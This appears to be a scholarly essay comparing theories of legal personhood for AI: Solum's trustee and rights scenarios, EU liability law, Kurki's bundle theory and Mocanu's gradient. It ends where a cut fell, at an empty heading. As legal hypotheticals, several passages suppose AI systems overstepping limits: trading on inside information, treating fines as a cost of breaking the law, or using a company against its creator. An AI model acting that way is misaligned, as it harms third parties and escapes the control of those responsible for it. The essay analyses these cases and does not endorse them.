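# Legal personhood for AI by degrees: Diana Mocanu's gradient, Visa Kurki's bundle theory and the all-or-nothing debate

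## Persons and things in law, and the proposals to make AI a person

Legal personhood is the status that allows an entity to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings, companies and states have it. Everything else, from bicycles to AI systems, is a thing that persons own, sell and answer for when it causes harm. Lawyers have argued since the early 1990s over whether some AI systems should become persons, and much of the argument has assumed that an entity must be either a person or a thing. Diana Mocanu, a legal scholar trained in Romania and at UCLouvain in Belgium, disputes that assumption and proposes a gradient, on which an AI system could hold some but not all of a person's legal positions. The proposal starts from the work of Visa Kurki, a Finnish legal philosopher whose bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separable positions.

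### What changes when a thing becomes a person

The division between persons and things goes back to Roman law, and the civil codes of continental Europe are still based on it. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, describes the two words as code for a "legal regime", meaning a set of consequences that follows once a court applies one of them.

If a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist and the law treats the robot as a thing, the cyclist has to find a person behind it to sue, such as the firm that ran it or the manufacturer. The court asks whether that person was careless or sold a defective product, and the robot is evidence. If the robot were a person, the cyclist could sue the robot itself. That would only be worth doing if the robot had money, so somebody would have to give it assets or insurance, and the court would need to know who speaks for it. The owner's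 position might change most. The owner of a thing can sell or scrap it, but may also have to pay for the harm it does. The shareholders of a company usually risk only what they put in, because the company's debts are its own. A robot that owed damages itself could shield the people who profit from it in the same way.

Companies are the standard proof that a legal person need not have a mind. Personhood lets hundreds of investors own property, sign contracts and appear in court as one party, and the company carries on when any of them sells their shares. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, an early and much-cited article, the American law professor Lawrence Solum (1992) suggests that a corporate person may be no more than a placeholder for the rights of human beings. Shareholders lose if a government seizes their company's land, which is why American companies have constitutional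 protection for their property, and even for their speech.

The legal line between persons and things has moved before, sometimes to odd places. Roman temples and medieval church buildings held rights. A court of admiralty can proceed against a ship and find it "guilty", and in a 1925 Indian case, which Solum also mentions, judges appointed counsel for a family idol in a dispute over its custody. Mocanu points out that earlier law also denied personhood to women and slaves. A change of label does not always change how the law treats something. Many European legal systems declare that animals are not things, but they supply no other category and still treat animals much like goods.

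### The orthodox view

The American jurist John Chipman Gray gave the classic English-language definition, which Solum quotes. In its technical legal meaning, a person is "a subject of legal rights and duties". Kurki calls this the orthodox view. On this view, a legal person is whatever holds, or can hold, rights and duties, and the definition doesn't mention a mind or a body. Solum therefore treats the question of whether an AI should be a person as the question of whether lawmakers can and should give it a set of rights and duties.

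Both sides of the AI debate can use this. A supporter of AI personhood can argue that giving a robot a single duty, to pay for the damage it causes, makes it the holder of a duty and therefore a person. An opponent will question whether a robot can "hold" a duty. Gray asked what the point could be of imposing a duty on an object that can neither understand the law nor act on it, and thought that calling an entity without "intelligence" and "will" a person was a fiction. Solum replied in a footnote that such a duty can influence what someone else does. If a tree is liable for the damage its falling branches do, a human being will call the tree trimmers.

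On the orthodox view, legal persons can hold quite different rights and duties, as a company and a human being do. But the view leaves no obvious room for being partly a person, because an entity either can hold rights and duties or can't. This is why much of the later debate treats personhood as a yes-or-no question.

### Solum's two thought experiments

In Solum's first scenario, somebody wants to appoint an AI as a trustee. A trustee holds property and manages it for the benefit of another person, on terms set by the trust's creator, the settlor. Solum imagines AI taking over this work in three stages. At first, a program makes the investments, sends out the payments and files the tax returns, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Later, the program outperforms human investors, settlors order their trustees to follow its advice, and one human signs papers for thousands of trusts.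 Finally, a settlor decides not to appoint a human trustee, perhaps to save the fee or to avoid the risk of embezzlement.

Solum first considers the objection that an AI trustee couldn't be held responsible. A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, and a program has no money. Solum answers that the AI could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. If punishment is meant to deter, Solum thinks this gap does no harm, because the system in the scenario is incapable of stealing. If punishment is meant to give people what they deserve or to teach the public a lesson, the answer is less clear, and Solum leaves the question open. The deterrence reply holds only because Solum has stipulated an honest machine, and another footnote concedes that a sufficiently intelligent AI might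 commit a crime on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information from other AIs.

The other objection is that a program may lack the judgment a trustee needs. Solum borrows an example from a standard American restatement of trust law: a settlor orders the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then the Russian Revolution breaks out. A program might go on buying because the price was low. Trustees must also be fair between a beneficiary who needs income today and another who will inherit the capital, and they have to decide when to settle a lawsuit. The terms of the trust could leave such decisions to a human, but Solum doesn't think this would make the human the real trustee. Suppose a friend of the settlor runs a trust for years, on the understanding that a lawyer will take over if anyone sues, and nobody ever does. We would not say that some unidentified lawyer had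 been the trustee all along.

Solum observes that trust law seems to settle the question of legal capacity "categorically", meaning that anyone who may run the simplest trust may also run the most complicated one. Solum found no authority for a limited-purpose trustee, so an AI would have to be able to run the most complicated trusts before it could lawfully run any. Solum then asks whether there should be "a more limited form of legal personhood" that would allow AIs to run only simple trusts. The advantages cited are lower costs and less theft, but Solum says no AI should serve if an unexpected lawsuit would leave the trust with nobody to make decisions.

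In the second, more distant scenario, an AI with broad abilities sues its owner, claiming that the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery, forbids anyone to own it. Solum notes that some rights for AIs would be easy to justify because they would serve people. Free speech for AIs, for example, might give human listeners more useful information. The article addresses the harder question of whether an AI could deserve constitutional rights for its own sake.

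Perhaps only humans can be persons. In Solum's view, the rights of companies don't refute this, because a company may be just a stand-in for humans. But our concept of a person developed when every person anyone had met was human, and daily dealings with capable machines could lead us to separate the idea of a person from that of a human. If a critic insists that shared biology is what counts, Solum can offer little in reply beyond a strong intuition that slave owners reasoned the same way about race. Another objection is that AIs are artefacts and so belong to their makers. Solum traces this to John Locke's argument that people own what their labour produces, and replies that parents do not own the children they make. Even an AI that began as property might gain its freedom later, or have some claim to due process in the meantime.

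Solum devotes most of his discussion to what he calls the "missing something" argument, that an AI lacks a soul, consciousness, intentionality (the capacity of thoughts and words to be about something), feelings, interests or free will. He sets aside souls and interests early because a court in a pluralist society should not base its decision on a contested theology or one view of the good life. He holds that an action is free if it results from reasoning and deliberation, which an AI might be capable of. He expects experience to settle the questions of consciousness, intentionality and feelings, and imagines a trial in which an AI testifies that it is conscious, after the court has dealt with its owner's objection that it is an exhibit, not a witness. The owner's lawyer calls the AI a zombie, and the AI's lawyer replies that nobody can directly observe a neighbour's mind either. Jurors who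 dealt every day with AIs that behaved like conscious beings would be inclined to believe the AI.

Solum states a limit to this. Behaviour is evidence of consciousness, but a well-confirmed theory of how brains produce consciousness could show that a convincing machine has only the outward signs of it. This limit matters more for today's language models than for the systems of 1992, because developers train today's models on human writing, which is full of talk about inner life.

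Solum asks a different question in each scenario. For the trustee, he asks whether an AI can do the job, and its inner life, if any, is irrelevant. For the AI that wants its freedom, competence still matters but is not enough. An AI might therefore be fit to hold title to property and defend lawsuits while having no claim to liberty or free speech. Solum gives no verdict on either kind of personhood, and thinks none is possible until life with AI makes the question urgent. "All-or-nothing" describes the trust law that Solum found, but not his own approach, since he separates the capacities of a trustee from the rights of a citizen and takes seriously a trustee with limited powers.

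### The electronic person of 2017

Twenty-five years later the idea reached a legislature. Delvaux (2016) submitted a draft report, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, to the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, and on 16 February 2017 the full Parliament adopted a resolution with the same title (European Parliament, 2017). Members were concerned about liability. They reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less they resemble simple tools in somebody's hands, and that where a robot makes its own decisions, the traditional rules may fail to identify anyone who has to pay compensation.

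The famous passage, point (f) of paragraph 59, covers "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", under which "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also mentions a wider option, "possibly applying electronic personality" where robots make decisions autonomously or deal with third parties on their own.

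Press coverage and later argument often overstated what the resolution said. It was not binding, because under the EU treaties Parliament can ask the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a proposal, but the Commission may decline. In paragraph 59, Parliament only asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible solutions, and it listed the electronic person last of six examples. A few paragraphs earlier, it had stated that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The annex, which set out what Parliament wanted in a directive, recommended a register of advanced robots, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Its recommendations on liability do not mention electronic persons.

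The other examples in paragraph 59 include compulsory insurance, like that for cars, and a compensation fund for all robots or for each category of them. Manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund could have limited liability. Each robot would have a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the limits of its liability for property damage. A robot with a public registration number, money set aside for its victims and a cap on what its backers owe would still be a thing in law, but it would already have much of what a small company has.

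### The return to people and companies

The electronic person drew immediate protest, including a 2018 open letter from experts in robotics, law and ethics, and the European Parliament soon changed course. Its second resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, adopted on 20 October 2020, states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Because it may still be impossible to trace a specific harmful act to a human decision, they proposed to hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. Operators of high-risk systems would be liable regardless of fault and would have to carry insurance, while other operators would escape liability only by proving that they had taken due care. Members went further in the annexed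 draft regulation, where they wrote that any change in the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

Mocanu reads the two resolutions as an "apparent change of tune" and is sceptical of the second. Mocanu argues that when production chains are long and causes are hard to separate, it may be wishful thinking to suppose that harm can always be traced to a person the victim can identify, so the victim may go uncompensated. Mocanu also thinks it premature to treat the matter as closed, because Parliament's words in 2017 were "in the long run". That point is fair. As for compensation, an electronic person would help the victim only if somebody had put money into it beforehand, and compulsory insurance can do as much without a new person. Mocanu reports the same difficulty from the official discussions, where civil liability was said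 to be worth something only if the liable party has assets.

No law the EU has enacted since then makes an AI system a person. The AI Act, its main law on AI, deals with safety and places duties on those who develop, sell or use the systems. The Act dates from July 2024, was amended in 2026, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

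A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant to deal with compensation by helping claimants in court. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), published on 6 October, records that the Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025.

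That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. A product now includes software, as the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains, so a victim can claim against the maker of a defective AI system without proving fault. As of 5 December 2026, the new rules are days from applying. They cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, and many pages still give that date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

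Its liability without fault would not cover money lost by Solum's trustee. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and that the bank JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. Some members of Parliament want new rules to replace the withdrawn directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the case for new rules with one of them, Brando Benifei, in light of recent incidents involving AI agents. They also discuss the difficulty of dividing responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split.

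The EU does not currently recognise AI systems as persons. But Parliament's 2017 list had already separated the register entry, the fund and the limited liability from the label "person", and Solum had imagined a trustee with only some of a trustee's powers. If the law can grant the parts of personhood separately, it is unclear whether an AI system must be either a person or not.

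## Visa Kurki's bundle theory and what it says about AI

Visa Kurki has tried to list the parts of legal personhood. He first argues that the orthodox definition of a legal person, as anything that holds or can hold rights and duties, covers the wrong entities.

### Rights without personhood, and persons without rights

The English word "right" has several meanings, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated in 1913. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) gives the example of Jane, who has a right to look into her neighbour's garden. This means only that Jane does nothing wrong by looking. The neighbour has no duty to preserve the view and may put up a tall fence. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has something stronger, a claim-right, because Maria has a duty to pay him.

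Theorists disagree about what makes Ali the holder of that right. On the will theory, he holds it because he controls Maria's duty, since he can demand the money or waive the debt. On the interest theory, he holds it because her duty serves his interests. Both theories give Ali a right, but they differ on foetuses and infants. In an earlier chapter, *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki points out that most lawyers regard a newborn as a person and a foetus as a non-person. Yet the interest theory gives a foetus rights, for instance against certain forms of abortion, so the orthodox view would make it a person. The will theory gives a newborn no rights, because it can neither demand nor waive anything, so the orthodox view would make it a non-person.

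Animals and slaves raise a similar problem. Animal welfare laws create duties that serve animals' interests, which is enough to give animals rights under the interest theory, but lawyers still class them as property. Slaves in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions even though their masters legally owned them.

So the orthodox definition, the modern theories of rights, and lawyers' settled beliefs about who is a person cannot all be true. Kurki rejects the definition. Its defenders could reject one of the others instead, for example by denying that the thin protection animals get from welfare laws amounts to a right.

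Many continental lawyers define a legal person as something with the capacity to hold rights, whether or not it holds any yet. Kurki replies with the imaginary case of Solveig, who can own property and make contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequences. She has the capacity to hold rights, but it would still be strange to call her a legal person. Legal personhood must therefore consist partly of protections that a person actually has.

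### The incidents of personhood

Kurki proposes that legal persons hold many particular rights and duties, which he calls incidents. He takes the model from ownership, which many lawyers analyse as a bundle of rights over a thing.

Some incidents are passive, so their holder need not be able to do anything. They include protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to benefit from contracts and similar arrangements, the capacity to own property, and freedom from being owned. Others concern remedies. Somebody can sue in the holder's name, the law can recognise an injury as harm to the holder, and the holder can count as the victim of a crime. The active incidents are "onerous" personhood, which is liability for what one does, and legal competences, such as being able to make a contract without a representative.

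The table applies the list to an infant, an adult of sound mind and a company with many shareholders.

| Incident | Infant | Adult | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life, liberty and body | Yes | Yes | Largely inapplicable, as it has no body |
| Benefiting from contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owning property | Yes, with a guardian in charge | Yes | Yes |
| Not being owned | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as investors own the shares |
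| Standing to sue | Yes, through a representative | Yes | Yes |
| Counting as harmed or as a crime victim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acting in law without a guardian | No | Yes | Yes, through its officers |
| Liability | No | Yes | Yes |

The infant and the company are both persons, although the infant lacks both active incidents and the company lacks at least one passive incident. Personhood is therefore a cluster property, meaning that no single incident is essential to it. Kurki also does not think that everything must be either a person or a thing. Medieval outlaws were neither, because they had lost their rights but nobody could own them.

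Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, a summary and critique of Kurki's 2019 book, finds no clear minimum in the book for how many incidents a legal person needs. Kurki groups the incidents because they work together. For example, an injured child gets compensation only if the law counts the injury as harm to her, lets someone sue in her name and allows her to own the money.

Children acquire the active incidents gradually, and Kurki uses Finland's law on religious affiliation to show how. Parents decide for a child under 12. From 12, the child can block a change, and from 15 she can join or leave a religious community with her parents' written consent. An adult decides alone. Kurki says the 15-year-old has a "dependent competence" because she can act in law but her parents can stop her.

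### Persons and platforms

A vet called Mary sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to protect her house from her practice's debts. Kurki says the law has created a second legal platform rather than a second person. By a legal platform he means a named set of legal positions that attaches to a person. The positions within a platform affect one another, so one bad loan can bankrupt Mary Inc. and hurt all its creditors, but those creditors cannot normally reach Mary's own assets. A company with many members is different, in Kurki's view, because the members form a group that can act, and the law gives that group the status of a person.

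An infant also has a platform, which a guardian runs for the infant's benefit. If tax falls due on land the infant owns, lawyers may say that the infant owes it, but Kurki thinks the duty falls on whoever is the guardian at the time, since nobody expects an infant to pay.

Kurki uses the distinction to reject the popular idea that a legislature can make anything a person. He asks what it would mean to make a particular sip of coffee a person. Lawmakers can create any number of platforms, but a person must be able to hold claim-rights or perform acts. He normally requires a holder of claim-rights to have "ultimate value", meaning that it matters for its own sake, and he ascribes such value to sentient beings. On this account, a statute that declares a river a person creates a platform, and Folková reports that Kurki attaches that platform to the sentient beings who depend on the river. She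 objects that his analysis of legal concepts becomes a moral judgement here. Kurki accepts that the criterion is partly ethical, so readers who value rivers for their own sake have no purely legal reason to agree with him.

### Three contexts for AI

Kurki (2019) applies his bundle theory to AI in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of *A Theory of Legal Personhood*. He doesn't argue for or against AI personhood, but says he wants "to provide a structure and framework for that debate". He separates three contexts: whether an AI has ultimate value, whether it can be legally responsible, and how it takes part in commerce.

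To examine ultimate value, Kurki imagines that people come to believe household robots feel pain, and that parliament passes a Robot Welfare Act against cruelty to them. If the robots do matter for their own sake, the Act gives them rights, and on the orthodox view they are therefore persons. Kurki doubts that they would be persons, because animals have similar protection without being persons. The robots would probably become persons if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide.

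On responsibility, Kurki answers the suggestion that AIs be built never to break the law by pointing out that a programmer could refuse, and could build a trading system that treats a fine as one more cost. Such a system would trade on inside information whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected penalty, so a higher penalty would change its behaviour. Solum had raised this possibility only in a footnote.

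Not everyone would want a perfectly obedient machine, either. In another of Kurki's examples, a party of twelve wants to book a whole small hotel, so the owner moves a family of four, who have a reservation, across the road at a 30 per cent discount. This breaches the family's contract but leaves everybody better off, and the owner might want an AI manager to do the same.

A fine would require the AI to own property. A court could instead order someone to disable it, and that threat could deter even an AI that felt no fear, because a disabled system cannot achieve its goals. The argument works only for an AI that can predict legal consequences and adjust to them, abilities Kurki assumes from the start.

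An AI without ultimate value cannot be a person in the way an infant is. The infant is a person because others owe her duties for her own sake, and nobody can owe such duties to something that has no value of its own. Any legal personhood the AI has must therefore rest on what it can do. The law can place duties on a system that responds to sanctions and give competences to one that keeps its agreements. Kurki doesn't require the system to feel or "really" understand anything. If its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing a contract, it makes sense for them to contract with it.

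### The trading program

Lawyers often sort commercial AI into tools, representatives and persons. Kurki thinks this sorting confuses how separate the AI's assets and debts are from its owner's with how far it can act without anyone's approval. These can vary independently. For example, a father's creditors may have no claim on his teenage daughter's savings, even though he controls how she spends them.

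His main example is an investment bank whose program buys and sells shares too fast for humans to check each trade. At present the program is a tool. It trades with the bank's money and in the bank's name, and every trade binds the bank, even bad ones. The bank may be able to sue the program's designer.

The law could instead treat the program as the bank's representative. The bank could then escape some trades that went beyond the program's authority, which would shift the risk to the other party. That party might want compensation from the program itself, which is possible only if the program has another incident of legal personhood, the ability to own property.

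The bank might go further and put the program in charge of a subsidiary. Kurki takes this idea from the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argued that the flexible US rules on limited liability companies already allow it. The founders remove the board and agree that the company will take whatever legal actions the program determines. The bank is no longer responsible for the subsidiary's debts. If the bank keeps a board that can cancel large trades, the program is dependent, like the Finnish 15-year-old. If the bank stays out of the trading altogether, the program acts independently.

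The program can now decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, and it has duties that the bank does not share. Under the orthodox view, it would be a legal person. Kurki disagrees, because the bank still owns the subsidiary and can end the arrangement at any time. He compares it to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master allowed a slave to trade with. The master's liability was limited to the value of the fund, he could take the fund back at will, and the slave remained a slave.

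In the last step, the bank withdraws from the company. A US model statute lets a limited liability company exist for ninety days without members, and Bayern argued that the founders can waive this limit. The company would then have no owner. Kurki does not vouch for that reading of the law, but he agrees that if it is right, the AI would be a legal person.

This creates a difficulty for his theory. Suppose Elisabeth owes $5,000 to such a company. Somebody must hold the claim-right to the money, but the AI has no ultimate value. Kurki answers that an AI can hold claim-rights as the administrator of a project that humans have set. If an AI runs a foundation to preserve an old manuscript and a newer model replaces it after five years, the claim-rights pass to the new model along with the job.

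But a programming error might lead the AI to use the company for a purpose that harms its creator and everyone else, so that the company no longer serves any human project. Kurki still classes the AI as a person, because a contractual duty owed to nobody would make no sense, though he adds that the legal system would "likely be committing a moral error". This is the least convincing part of the chapter. Like the AI, an idol has no ultimate value, yet Kurki denies that it can be a person and assigns its platform to whoever administers it. He treats the AI as a person only because no one else is left to hold its rights.

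### What changed by 2023

In the 2019 chapter, Kurki used separateness and independence mainly to describe commerce. In the 2023 book, he applies them to active personhood in general and adds a further dimension, which is how much responsibility for harm rests with the AI rather than its owner or maker. A trading program could then have full power to make contracts while its designers were held responsible for any crimes it committed.

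The 2023 book also examines a Virginia statute that gives delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Some scholars conclude that the robots have rights, but Kurki is sceptical because the same code also refers to the rights of bicycles. Even if the robots have rights, they lack nearly every incident of personhood. For example, a driver who crushed one would presumably compensate its owner.

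In the later book, Kurki still takes no position on whether AI systems should be persons, although he now describes their personhood as "a very real and imminent prospect".

### A simpler rival

In *Shaving Ockham* (2021), Fasel argues that the bundle theory is more complicated than it needs to be. Fasel, who writes mainly about animals, defines a legal person as a holder of *fundamental* rights, meaning strong protections of basic interests that the holder or a representative can enforce in court. Animals and foetuses have only thin rights, so they are not persons. Slaves were not persons either, because they lacked fundamental rights. Infants have such rights and so are persons, as are companies in many countries, which have at least a right to property. This definition is much shorter than Kurki's list and accounts for the same beliefs about who is a person. Fasel also argues that the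 animal rights lawyers whom Kurki criticises already had something like this definition in mind.

Kurki acknowledges the proposal and concedes that the orthodox view is easier to explain. As a partial compromise, he suggests calling anything that holds rights or duties a "legal subject" and reserving "legal person" for entities with enough of the bundle. His account of companies provides a better reply to Fasel. He notes that US courts give companies some constitutional rights and European human rights law generally does not, but companies are legal persons in both places. In both, they own property, make contracts and pay damages. Fasel expressly leaves duties aside. This omission matters little for animals, but an AI without ultimate value could be a person only through its duties and competences, so a test of fundamental rights would leave out most of what matters about its personhood.

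### Single rights, clusters and degrees

Novelli, Floridi and Sartor (2025), in *AI as Legal Persons*, divide the debate along similar lines. On a "singularist" view, which is close to the orthodox one, a single right or duty is enough to make something a legal person. On a "cluster" view, for which they cite Kurki, a person has a large set of legal roles, with the adult human as the standard case. A singularist would ask whether an AI has some feature that earns other non-humans a particular right. If it were sentient, it might deserve the protection from cruelty that animals have. A cluster theorist would ask which existing set of legal roles suits the AI. An AI that resembled a child would get protection but no power to contract alone, while one that resembled a company would get that power but not the protection. Novelli and colleagues see no agreed test for either comparison, because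 the answer depends on how demanding a notion of sentience or rationality one adopts.

In Banteka's study of US case law, the condition for personhood that courts cited most often was a basis in statute, at 45 per cent, followed by the right to sue and be sued, at 15 per cent. Novelli and colleagues, who discuss the study, call the reliance on such rights circular, because the right to sue is supposed to result from personhood. The bundle theory removes some of the circularity because Kurki regards personhood as mostly a conclusion that lawyers draw once they know an entity's legal position, so the right to sue is part of what makes it a person. But on this view, calling an AI a person does little to help a judge decide whether it may sue.

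In *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, Kurki holds that legal personhood is "not binary but rather a matter of degree", and Folková finds the same position in his 2019 book. In 2023, Kurki adds that an entity may be a person and a thing at once, each to a limited extent. He accepts that the category of legal persons has fuzzy borders, which exposes it to the sorites problem, the puzzle of where a vague category begins.

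Kurki still gives yes-or-no verdicts. In his view, the program that runs the bank's subsidiary has "some features of legal personhood" but is not a legal person outright, while the program that runs the ownerless company is one. The main difference is that nobody owns the second company or can close it down. Kurki gives no general rule for how much weight that should have relative to the other incidents.

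## Diana Mocanu's gradient and how it differs from the bundle

Mocanu accepts most of Kurki's theory. In her 2022 article, she uses it to examine a proposal to give AI systems a status from German law, which already grants some entities only parts of a person's legal position. She doesn't suggest replacing the bundle with a gradient until near the end of the article.

### Partial legal capacity

German law lets an unborn child inherit from a father who dies before the birth, and it protects the child's health against injury before birth. German lawyers call this partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), meaning that the child has only the legal capacities that specific rules give it. Gruber (2014) gives this example in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects in Electronic Commerce* and adds that German courts have recognised the partial capacity of associations of flat owners.

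A company that its founders have set up but not yet registered is in a similar position. It can buy equipment and hire staff, but it can't yet do anything that requires registration. Mocanu finds the same idea in the Romanian civil code, where an unregistered company can take on rights and duties only to the extent necessary for the company to come into being.

Mocanu notes that unborn children and unregistered companies are on their way to becoming full persons, so their partial capacity is transitional. The flat owners' association is a better model for an AI system because it can keep its limited capacities for as long as the building stands.

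Gruber traces the idea of partial legal capacity to the jurist Eugen Ehrlich, who in 1909 described how legal capacity had developed through intermediate stages, with political, family and property rights limited in different ways at different times. Mocanu dates the concept's definition to the 1930s and reports that Germany misused it to justify gradually removing rights from Jews before the Second World War. The reasoning was that if legal capacity has many parts that depend on specific rules, the state can change those rules one at a time. The concept survived in court judgments about the unborn and unregistered companies.

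In *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems*, the German law professor Schirmer (2019) proposes partial legal capacity for AI. He agrees with the European Parliament that autonomous systems leave gaps in responsibility, but thinks that full personhood would lead into a "humanization trap". Once the law recognises something as a person, it presumes that it has a person's rights, and anyone who wants to withhold one must give a reason. Lawmakers would have to explain, for example, why a warehouse robot has no claim to worker protection. Partial legal capacity reverses this burden, because the system starts with no legal capacities and lawmakers add one only if the system's function requires it.

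Schirmer says today's systems function as "sophisticated servants". A self-driving car drives to take its passenger somewhere, and a trading algorithm trades for whoever deploys it. Such systems would get the legal capacities a servant needs, such as the capacity to make contracts on the master's behalf. Schirmer doesn't think protecting them from their masters is urgent, and recommends the status partly because it buys time.

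The presumption behind the trap is weaker than Schirmer suggests. Companies are legal persons, and nobody has to justify denying them sick leave. But American companies did acquire constitutional rights, so the worry has some basis. The German legal theorist Marietta Auer rejects the remedy itself. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), she responds to a similar proposal by Gunther Teubner, arguing that partial legal capacity for software agents is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks he identifies.

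Starting from zero is cautious for a machine, but the history shows that it is dangerous for human beings, because they then have only the rights that somebody has decided to give them. For Mocanu, lawmakers can add or remove most elements of personhood, but they cannot deprive humans of their human rights.

### An argument in two directions

Mocanu argues that partial legal capacity, which Schirmer proposes, is a possible answer for AI only if personhood is a bundle of separable positions, as Kurki's theory holds. An all-or-nothing view has no room for an entity that can sign a lease but cannot do the other things a person can. She adds that if this status can be applied to AI systems, its flexibility further supports the bundle theory. On her reading, what Schirmer calls a halfway status might be personhood "albeit as a smaller bundle".

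The "only if" is too strong. Schirmer presents partial legal capacity as an alternative to personhood, so a lawyer could accept it as a third category and still believe that personhood is all or nothing. German courts, for example, could let an unborn child inherit without needing Kurki's theory. In her conclusion, Mocanu makes the slightly weaker claim that accepting the status means accepting the bundle theory or "at the very least" that personhood is a cluster concept. Even that claim doesn't follow if the status lies outside personhood.

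The argument in the other direction is stronger. The German examples show that a working legal system can separate the capacity to inherit from the capacity to contract, as Kurki's theory would lead us to expect. They are not decisive, because the orthodox view also allows different persons to hold different rights. But the unborn child is hard to explain on that view, as Kurki pointed out.

### From a bundle to a gradient

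Mocanu's first reason for going beyond the bundle is the sorites problem. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it would follow that no amount of sand is a heap. The argument also works in reverse. If an adult with every incident is a person, and removing one incident never makes the difference, then an entity with no incidents is a person too. Something must be wrong with this argument, but it is hard to say which removal makes the difference. Mocanu concludes that the bundle theory's threshold for personhood looks rather arbitrary.

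She also dislikes the word "bundle" because it suggests random items artificially tied together. She thinks a gradient is a better image for a cluster property, and compares it to colour models such as RGB, which screens use to mix red, green and blue light. Changing the amount of one component produces a different colour, just as adding or removing a right moves an entity to a different place on the gradient.

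An entity's place on the gradient also depends on what kinds of incidents it has, so it can be a person for some purposes only. Mocanu finds it unclear in Kurki's theory how an entity's purpose relates to its legal competences, and suggests that function could link the two. She uses "function" to mean what people make a system do for them, which may be much less than it can technically do. Founders set out a company's function in its articles of association, but usually draft these so broadly that hardly anyone can challenge a transaction for falling outside them. For AI systems, Mocanu suggests public registries of functions and of the capacities needed to perform them.

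The name "gradient" comes from philosophy. On one recent reading, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Anne Finch Conway thought that creatures lie along a spectrum, with some more of a person than others. Mocanu's source for this reading is a University of Minnesota web page about research that was still under way. On this view, there may be a threshold for being a person, and some conditions may be sufficient for crossing it, but none is necessary.

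Mocanu calls her suggestions "incipient ideas" that could perhaps develop into a theory with further research.

### How much of this is new

The claim that personhood comes in degrees is already Kurki's, so the gradient has to differ from the bundle in some other way.

Mocanu's gradient does not escape the sorites problem. It would if lawyers only described where an entity stands on the gradient and stopped asking whether it is a person. But statutes use the word "person", and a judge applying one cannot answer "to some extent". Mocanu also keeps thresholds. She says that both her theory and Kurki's bundle theory have them, and that both reject the view that anything can be a person, since a status that lawmakers could stretch without limit would become meaningless.

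Kurki has a partial answer to the problem that fits the bundle better. The sorites argument is persuasive for sand because there are thousands of grains and they are alike, whereas Kurki's incidents are few and very different. Removing an adult's standing to sue over a parking fine would change little, but making her someone's property would change almost everything. So a single incident may sometimes make the difference. Both Kurki and Mocanu would still need to say how much each incident matters.

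Mocanu's complaint about the word "bundle" applies to the metaphor, not the theory. Kurki groups the incidents because they work together, and Mocanu also describes them as interconnected. Her own metaphor can mislead too, because a gradient suggests smooth change, while most incidents come in steps, so that an entity either can or cannot own a house, for example.

Kurki already sorts incidents into passive and active kinds, and he never simply counts them.

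The colour comparison is more promising, but it doesn't fit Conway's spectrum. A scale of more and less has one dimension, while RGB has three, so it makes no sense to ask whether pure red is more of a colour than pure green. Colours can be ranked only after reducing each to one number, such as brightness, which requires weighting red, green and blue. The usual formula for converting a colour photograph to greyscale gives green far more weight than blue because human eyes are more sensitive to green. There is no comparable basis for deciding how many powers to contract are worth one protection against being killed.

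Mocanu has reason to prefer the version with several dimensions. Earlier in the same article, she cites the Polish legal scholar Sylwia Wojtczak's criticism of arguments that compare AI systems to animals or companies. Such arguments suggest a single hierarchy that ranks everything by its similarity to human beings. Conway's spectrum looks much like this hierarchy.

The gradient's main addition to the bundle theory is its use of function. Kurki describes which incidents an entity has and whether they amount to personhood. Schirmer's rule, which Mocanu builds into the gradient, helps lawmakers decide which incidents to grant based on the entity's function. It works best for a system with one job. A general-purpose AI model may book flights for one customer and negotiate leases for another, so a registry would have to list each deployment separately, or the entry would become as vague as a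 company's articles of association.

### A purchasing agent

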